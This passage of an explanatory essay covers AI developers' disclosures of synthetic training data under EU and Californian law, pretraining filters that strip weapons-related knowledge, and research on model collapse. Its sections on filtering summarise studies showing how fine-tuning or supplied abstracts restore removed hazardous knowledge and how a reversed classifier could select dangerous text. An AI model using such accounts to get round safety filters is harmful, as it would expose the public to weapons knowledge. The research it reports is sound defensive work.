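The "other models" could be earlier versions of Claude, special-purpose generators that Anthropic never released, or another company's products. The sentence refers to training as a whole, so it is unclear whether the synthetic text went into pretraining. Anthropic also mentions cleaning and filtering, including "deduplication and classification", but does not say in the card whether it used a model's output to train any of the classifiers.

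Google has disclosed less. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece published by Open Future in December 2025, complains that Google and OpenAI both gave only very brief descriptions of the training data for Gemini 3 and GPT-5 in the models' cards.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced the most ambitious use of a predecessor model. He had already claimed in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024 and that developers would have to turn to synthetic data (Fortune, 2025). Chen called a milder claim, that little new public data was left, "somewhat accurate but not fully accurate", because OpenAI kept finding more public and licensed sources.

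Later in 2025 Musk said that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which it might release as Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for the training.

This goes beyond rephrasing. Moonshot AI checks each rewrite against its source, and that check would reject the changes Musk wanted. If Grok marked the railway engineer's six millimetres as an error, it would substitute its own figure, and the next Grok would be trained on that figure instead of the engineer's.

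Computing power would hardly have been an obstacle. If the rewriter used 100 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure), read 10 trillion tokens and wrote as many, it would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rules of thumb given earlier. That is about a tenth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. But on its own, Musk's announcement is evidence only of what he intended, not that any version of Grok was trained on a rewritten corpus.

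### The European form

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop general-purpose AI models must each publish a summary of their training data, and the summary has to be "sufficiently detailed". The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's notice to developers, and enforcement began a year later. Developers must fill in a standard form, which the Commission describes in *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) as a "common minimal baseline".

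In the part of the form on synthetic data, the developer ticks yes or no to indicate whether it created AI-generated data to train the model, or had someone create it on its behalf. If yes, it states whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It also names the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market, and gives information about any others, including its own unreleased ones. The form has no field for the amount of synthetic data or the stage of training in which the developer used it.

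OpenAI's filings are the most informative documents that any of these companies has published on the subject. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and its counterparts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the company names these generators:

| New model | On the EU market from | Date of the summary | Generators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5, o-series models, GPT-4 family |
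| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

OpenAI was legally required to make these declarations, and they concern named models, so they deserve more weight than a remark at a product launch. They show that the practice Bubeck described continued after GPT-5 and that the generators are often very recent models. OpenAI also declares that none of the three new models is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which suggests that it used the earlier models to produce data and did not just continue training them.

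The lists are incomplete, because OpenAI introduces each one with "including". It also says it uses "specialized internal and third-party models" but doesn't name them. Other companies' models may therefore have written some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, as Alibaba's did for Nvidia, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which models.

All three filings describe what the unnamed models do in the same way. The models fill gaps in domains, languages, tasks or formats where specialised data is scarce, and may generate examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety and evaluation. Examples for instruction following and safety are usually used in post-training, but filling gaps in languages or formats could just as well mean rewriting web pages for pretraining, as DatologyAI does. OpenAI's wording would fit either a few million practice problems or several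 trillion tokens of rephrased text.

The dates in OpenAI's filing for GPT-6 Astra confirm that the filing covers more than pretraining. OpenAI's crawler stopped collecting pages for the model in about May 2026, but the company gives 6 August, four weeks before the release, as the latest date for the model's data. Material that recent most likely went into the last stages of training.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, does not list the models used to generate synthetic data, according to an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades these documents. The lab also found that Common Crawl is the only dataset the summary describes individually. Developers must name on the form any generators that are on the market, so Anthropic either used only models that are not on the market or left out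 required information.

### Predecessors that the form does not cover

Developers don't have to list a model in the section on synthetic data if it only annotated text. If GPT-5.5 had graded sample pages and OpenAI had trained a classifier on the grades, the pages the classifier kept would still count as crawled web text. Similarly, Meta would not have had to list Llama 2 there for helping to choose Llama 3's pretraining text. OpenAI says that it filtered crawled text "for quality and safety", which could mean a few simple rules or a classifier trained on a language model's grades. It mentions "model-based classifiers" only as one possible means of removing illegal material.

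Text written by earlier models can also end up under other headings. OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with its programming tool Codex, and it lists these as user data. If OpenAI keeps the answers as well as the questions, earlier models wrote some of this data. The crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until 2026 and must have picked up many web pages that people wrote with chatbots. A developer who downloaded the rewritten half of a public corpus such as Nemotron-CC could list it as a public dataset, because the synthetic-data question covers only text that the developer created or had someone create.

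The form is no more precise about the total amount of text. The developer picks one of three ranges: less than a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Kieran Maynard compares the filings and calls the form "deliberately modest". The middle range is wide enough to include both phi-1, whose training data had about 7 billion tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Maynard found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all fall in the top range. SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, does too.

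Many filings were late or missing. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 date from the last days before enforcement began, more than seven months after GPT-5.2 reached the European market. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes how hard the documents were to find. It also criticizes ambiguous language about synthetic data and Google's practice of filing one document for a whole family of models, even when it trained them quite differently.

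The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
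| Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades apply only to the forms. Phi-4 has the worst pair of grades on the list, although Microsoft's technical report gives the share of synthetic text in its pretraining mixture and the number of passes over it. None of OpenAI's three filings gives this information. A paper written before the rules applied can therefore be far more useful than the document the law requires.

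The list also shows that a model's predecessors can be traced only a short way back. GPT-5.6 helped to write GPT-6 Astra's data, but the lab found a summary only for the Luna version of GPT-5.6, not for Sol or Terra. The lab notes that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate summary for Sol if Sol is based on Luna. GPT-5, whose synthetic curriculum started the discussion, is not on the list, and neither is any model from Alibaba, whose Qwen3 models rewrote much of Nvidia's data. Claude Opus 5.5 has a summary that the lab has yet to grade, and Gemini 4 Argon has no entry.

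### California's AB 2013

California's own disclosure law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer a generative AI system to Californians (*Civil Code section 3111*, Public.Law). The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information, and a guide for companies on the legal site Mondaq lists synthetic data use among the things to document.

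OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Its only statement about synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." OpenAI does not say which systems use the data, what generated it or what it is for. The summary gives about 2018 as the start of data collection, but OpenAI's European filing for GPT-6 Astra dates the start of crawling to about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may reflect pages that others collected, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry in these documents.

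Goodwin describes Anthropic's Californian document as more structured than OpenAI's. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Claude wrote Anthropic's document, citing its headings and bullet points. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a text, and a document drafted by a model can still be accurate.

Inflection AI, a smaller company, discloses slightly more. It says in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that some of its own datasets were "generated using synthetic distilled data". Distillation normally means training one model on the output of another, so this suggests that an earlier model produced the data, though Inflection does not name that model in the statement.

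xAI has challenged the law in court. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the company argues that the law is too vague because it leaves terms such as "high-level" and "datasets" undefined, and that it would force companies to reveal trade secrets. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI reply that OpenAI and Anthropic managed to comply without disclosing anything sensitive. That is a fair point against xAI, and it also means that a law without a trade-secret exemption has so far revealed very little about synthetic data.

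### Shares, generators and effects

Nobody outside these companies can work out what share of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining tokens was written by a model. The same boxes on the European form would be ticked whether the share was 1 percent or 60 percent, and Anthropic's sentence about "other models" would be true in either case. Only some of the models that generated data for OpenAI's models are known, and none are known for Claude from the public statements described here.

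The effect of the synthetic text is just as unclear, because none of these statements includes an ablation of it. The open reports from Nvidia and DatologyAI remain better evidence of what rewritten text contributes, but their results may not apply to closed developers' methods. In Nvidia's experiments, rewriting raised a model's average score by about a point, and OpenAI's method may work much better than that or no better.

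The European Commission permits some of this secrecy deliberately. Its *General FAQ* explains that the form asks for more detail about some kinds of source than others to protect trade secrets. The AI Accountability Lab expects the form to change over time and has sent its findings to the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for the form. If the form also asked for the synthetic share of the text in broad ranges, competitors would learn little about how a company prompts its generators, but readers could tell a model like phi-4 from one trained on a few synthetic exercises.

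## Filters that remove dangerous knowledge

Developers can also use an earlier model to filter dangerous knowledge out of a new model's pretraining data, usually the knowledge someone would need to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The procedure is like FineWeb-Edu's, but the earlier model grades sample documents for hazardous content, and the developer trains a classifier on those grades and deletes the documents it flags.

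Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data because it is hard to remove from a trained model. A chat model that refuses to explain something usually still has the information in its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning for a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undoes existing safeguards.

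### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published the most detailed account of such a filter. They started from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone building a weapon would need. The benchmark's creators had also collected 24,453 biology papers containing such knowledge.

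Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text from 15,231 of these papers. In a second round, it confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Software searches every document for these terms and sends any document with two or more to the second stage. Over 91 percent of the pretraining documents do not reach that stage.

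The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model. Just over a third of its training examples were scientific papers that experts had already sorted, and Llama 3.3 70B graded about 75,000 web pages to add variety. A smaller Llama model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles so the classifier would recognise the same content outside a journal. None of the text written by the Llama models entered the pretraining corpus.

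O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM's corpus. A classifier trained partly on GPT-4's answers had therefore already chosen most of the web pages before the new filter removed some. Their "strong" filter uses no classifier of its own and deletes every document that the keyword list catches, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each combination of filters. In the column headed "answers scored separately", the model never sees the four options together, and the software picks the one the model rates most probable. Guessing yields 25 percent in both WMDP columns.

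| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords, then classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
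| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

When the software scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the prompt included all the options, filtering cut their margin over guessing by between a third and a half. Some of the remaining margin probably came from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full benchmark. The researchers had already removed the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

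Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1 in one part of the paper and 51.9 in another, so I would not read much into the gain.

The full two-stage filter added 0.83 percent to the training compute. Generating synthetic examples for the classifier took about half of that, and this amount stays the same for a larger model. If the classifier had to check the same share of documents in Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens, the whole filter would have taken less than 0.01 percent of the training compute.

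### Putting the knowledge back

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing hazardous.

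The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and, by the usual rule of thumb, 0.04 percent of the compute used to train the model. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, because making WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless material WMDP uses in its place.

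An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the paper directly, so the model may add little. But it could add more if the hard part is combining information from many papers, which people often use capable models to do.

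The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not substantially improve on filtering, and it often raised the hazardous-knowledge score. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and examples of bad behaviour in the prompt more easily caused it to misbehave. They argue that a model needs precise knowledge to give a laboratory procedure, but not to be rude or agree to a harmful request. The *International AI Safety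 Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

### Harmless pages that the filter removes

On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list flagged 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a weakness of filtering, but attributes them to the classifier rather than the keyword list.

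For ordinary web pages the list was probably worse than that. Llama 3.3 70B graded 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and classified only about 11 percent of them as hazardous. By those classifications, the strong filter removed about eight harmless web pages for every hazardous one.

Adding the classifier helps less than one might expect, because the researchers set its cut-off very low. The classifier discards a document if it rates any part as more than about 1 percent likely to be hazardous. It removed, for example, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. With the cut-off at 50 percent, the two stages would have removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents.

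Losing an article about basketball does little harm, but the classifier also removed a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant bacteria. A model for doctors should know these things, and their absence would barely change its scores on general benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much, and they regard better precision as an engineering problem. Some of the difficulty is in defining what counts as dangerous, since the same paper on how a virus spreads may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

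### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published a study of filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising such text, ranging from matching a list of names to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against a written policy.

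No labelled documents were available for testing the classifiers, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those too. It answered harmless science questions for half of the test set, and a version without refusals answered WMDP questions for the other half. The Claude judge had the highest F1 score on this test, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model scanned it instead.

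Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter. At the cut-off they chose, the filter lowered the score on WMDP from 33.7 ± 0.4 percent to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent. Guessing yields 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores for prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

The effect looks real but modest, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues also left open whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge. Their most instructive result may be that hazardous knowledge rose slightly, instead of falling, when they added the Claude judge as a second check after the small model. They suspect that the judge had done well on documents written by Claude because those were unlike real web pages. A developer can easily overrate a filter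 when a model writes both the filter's standard and the material used to test it.

### Which released models used one

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is the clearest disclosure of such filtering for a widely used model. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of these two open-weight models for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, whose own data presumably went through them too. OpenAI's companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that the company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Neither document mentions whether the filters relied on a language model's grades, so gpt-oss is a confirmed case of hazard filtering but only a possible case of filtering by an earlier model.

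Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google's Gemma team among the developers that filter pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues, who checked much the same documents in 2025, report that none of these developers gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. "Harmful content" can also mean material unrelated to weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. O'Brien wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had seen little about data filtering from open-source developers.

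Models of biological sequences provide firmer examples. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes both exclusions and notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can restore some of the dual-use capability. A developer can probably make such exclusions using the species labels in a database. Web pages have no such labels, so developers use a language model to supply them.

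### Removing words instead of pages

In 2026 researchers looked for filters that discard less of the good text. Suppose the railway engineer had added a paragraph on how a doctor treated the stationmaster's pneumonia. A medical filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the text about railways with it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the new model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

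The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. The labels came from the internal activity of an existing language model, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits into recognisable features. The researchers then used those labels to train classifiers that need little compute. Filtering individual tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering whole documents, and it preserved more knowledge of biology.

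Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as lost compute. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both filters worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because large models might learn a lot from the few hazardous documents a filter misses. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. They also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so learning to refuse questions about a subject apparently doesn't require knowledge of it.

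Shilov and colleagues change the training as well as the data. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, steer what the model learns from flagged text into that part, and then erase that part. Mislabelled documents do less damage this way, because much of what the model learns from them also ends up in the reserved part. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, the method slowed general learning by 6 percent. Restoring the removed knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same number as after strict filtering.

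*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the corpus and also periodically trains the model to predict medical text worse. Fine-tuning a billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's level then took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the hazardous sentences, because the knowledge in them is often useful to legitimate scientists. It puts a special marker in front of each sentence and later trains the model to give hazardous answers only when the marker is present. The knowledge stays in the model, however, and Chen and colleagues object to an older method of this kind, arguing that users may still be able to extract it.

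### The same operation as a quality filter

A program that ranks pages by hazard differs from one that ranks them by quality in its training examples and in which end of the ranking the developer discards. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, including fastText, the type of classifier that DCLM uses to find good pages. A developer who used the same software but trained on the documents that a hazard filter removes would get a more dangerous model. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their filter removed.

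A rule that stopped AI systems from selecting training text would stop hazard filters along with quality filters. A rule limited to classifiers would still allow the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which only matches words, even though Llama chose the words. To permit hazard filters and bar quality filters, lawmakers would have to distinguish them by purpose, but one filter can serve both purposes. For example, DCLM's organisers tested an AskLLM prompt that covered both whether a page was informative and whether it was free of harmful content, and a single score decided whether the page stayed.

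## What a generation inherits from the model that made its data

An earlier model that filters data influences a new model only through the pages it removes, but one that writes data can also pass on its mistakes, its limited range and possibly its dispositions. Researchers have studied the loss of range, called model collapse, most closely. They disagree about how serious it is, partly because they define it differently.

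### Errors in generated text

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often generated text is wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages and taught it to write a new document related to a given one. They then trained a fresh model on the original pages and the generated documents. The generator's knowledge came only from those web pages, since no outside model wrote any of the text.

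One seed document is a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. Its author thinks Caffe Calabria is by far the best and complains that Café Lestat buys Calabria's beans but its baristas can't make a good espresso. One generated version calls Café Lestat the stand-out and its baristas amazing. The new text is fluent and on topic, so a quality classifier probably wouldn't reject it.

Automated fact-checking found errors in 1.8 percent of the real documents, compared with 15.1 percent of those generated by a model trained on 10 billion tokens and 8.7 percent of those generated by a model trained on 50 billion. The new models still benefited from the generated text, as phi-1 did from its error-filled textbooks. In the smaller experiment, a model trained on 20 repetitions of the real pages averaged 47.7 percent on six sets of questions, while one trained partly on generated text averaged 50.0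 percent. The second model scored higher even on TriviaQA's factual questions, with 25.9 percent against 22.5. In the larger experiment, the average gain was only 0.8 points.

The scores can't show whether the new model also learned the errors, because no benchmark tests details like the baristas at Café Lestat. In its work on phi-4, Microsoft found that models trained only on synthetic text made up facts more often, which suggests that the usual benchmark averages don't measure some of the damage.

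### How rare subjects disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes what happens when each model learns from the previous one's output. In early model collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, which are the things that rarely occur in the original text. In late collapse, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original.

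Tails can disappear even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages, each on a different subject, and one of them is the engineer's page about rail gaps. A perfect model of this corpus gives each subject a probability of 1 percent. It writes 100 new pages and picks the subject of each at random. The chance that none of them is about rail gaps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the next model trains only on the new pages, it has no way to recover a missing subject. On average, the corpus shrinks like this:

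| Generations of model-written text | Subjects left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

After about 200 generations, every page is about the same subject. A larger sample slows this. If the model wrote 10,000 pages, each subject would get about 100 of them, and the first generation would almost certainly lose none. But the web also contains facts that appear on only one page in a billion, so even a very large sample leaves some out. Real models also introduce other errors, because a network may be too small to represent the original distribution and training may not find the best parameters.

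To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 (higher is worse). When they kept a random tenth of it, performance degraded only slightly. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

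The experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than its fame suggests, because Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that Meta had already pretrained. They chose not to train models from scratch because of the carbon emissions. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare ones by design. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the 2023 version of the experiment perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. This is a real loss, but it did not make the later models useless.

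### Adding text instead of replacing it

In the example of the 100 pages, the damage becomes permanent because the developer throws the old pages away, which developers seldom do. If they add the new pages to the old ones, the engineer's page stays in the corpus and no subject can vanish, though some will become more common than others.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. In each generation, they had the latest model write as many stories as the original collection held, then trained a new model from fresh weights. When the new stories replaced the old, the error on held-out original stories rose with every generation, and an eighth-generation model wrote about "Grandma's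 possibilitant". The error stayed level or fell when the team kept the old stories and added the new ones. Having more text to train on explains only part of the difference, because models trained on an ever larger amount of purely synthetic text, without the old stories, still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a bound for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each fitted model generates the data for the next. After *n* generations, the expected error is:

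replacing: *c* × *n*

accumulating: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Here *c* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the amount of noise, *d* the number of quantities to estimate, and *T* the number of examples added per generation. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacing the data multiplies the original error by 10, while accumulating it multiplies the error by only 1.55. Accumulating adds less error because the tenth generation's data is only a tenth of the total, so it contributes a hundredth of the squared error it would if it replaced the earlier data.

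The stories in this experiment came from TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at kindergarten level, so the "real" data was already synthetic and contained few rare facts that later models could lose. The team also tested photographs of faces, which vary more. With these, the error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Keeping the original data therefore limits the average error but does not guarantee that a model still reproduces the rarer details.

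### What the theory adds

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the accumulation result to exponential families, which include the bell curve and many other standard distributions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) go further in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proving that accumulation keeps a model close to the truth even as the human share of the data approaches zero, provided that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and each generation adds enough examples. The number of examples required grows only very slowly with the number of generations.

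Barzilai and Shamir also construct distributions without that smoothness for which accumulation fails. In one case, the first model is excellent, but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong even though all the original data is still there. They think neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from a proof about idealised models.

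Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: even 1 percent of synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. Their setting has only one generation. A share *p* of the training examples comes from a source that gets the relationship between input and answer wrong in a consistent way. With unlimited data, the model's error then levels off at roughly

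*p*² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how wrong the source is. The word "strong" refers to the fact that more data won't remove this error. The error itself may be tiny. At a share of 1 percent it is a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, and at phi-4's 40 percent it would be about a sixth.

The two results are compatible because they assume different generators. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' generators err at random, and their errors shrink as the amount of data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues' generator repeats the same error forever. A model that rephrases web pages probably makes both kinds of error. It will sometimes miscopy a number, and it will leave out the stationmaster nearly every time. But the regression leaves out any advantages synthetic text may have over real text, such as less noise or clearer explanations, so it can't predict whether rewriting helps on balance.

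*Model non-collapse* (2025) gives a more moderate warning. It shows that, for distributions over separate outcomes, ubiquitous synthetic data changes how fast a model improves with more data, and that no better estimation method can avoid this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output. It finds that a model collapses if some chain connects it to an unstable source, one without enough reliable data of its own. A model that trains only on synthetic text can stay sound if the model generating that text has sound sources. This network setting is closer to actual practice, in which Nvidia trains on text from Alibaba's models, so Nvidia's risk depends partly on how Alibaba chose its data.

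Some of the remaining disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment on faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, has a stake in the milder reading, but his team still regards the disappearance of rare material as a real threat.

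### A thousand models and one generation

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text in three forms: encyclopedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, and textbooks written from keywords. The researchers measured how well each model predicted human-written text from 14 areas and from Wikipedia.

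| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rewrites | No better than web text | Clearly better than web text | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No better than web text | Clearly better than web text | About 50% in small runs, nearer 30% in larger ones |
| Textbooks | Much worse than web text | With a third textbooks, better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Under 5% in many small runs, more in larger ones |

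At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture containing one-third rephrased text reached the same loss (the prediction error that training reduces) five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text caused no degradation, but that model-written textbooks produced patterns like those predicted by research on model collapse.

The example of the 100 pages suggests why the two kinds differ. A rewriter that works through every page produces a version of each, so no subject disappears, although details within a page might. A model that writes textbooks from keywords has to supply the content from what it learned in training, and it reproduces common facts more readily than rare ones. But "collapse" describes the textbook results only loosely, because the study tested a single generation and could not observe a decline from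 one generation to the next. Its fitted curves also project that, with unlimited data and model size, even textbooks would outperform web text. The poor scores may partly reflect how short the textbooks' chapters were, at about 450 tokens on average.

The 30 percent figure is not a general limit either. Kang and colleagues compared everything with unfiltered Common Crawl, which gives a rewriter more to clean up than a corpus like FineWeb-Edu does. They also measured how well models predict varied human text, whereas Microsoft, which made over half of phi-4's training text synthetic, cared most about reasoning tests. Kang and colleagues' projections for larger models are less favourable to synthetic text. With a fixed 50 billion training tokens, they expect models trained only on rewrites to fall behind models trained on web text as the models grow.

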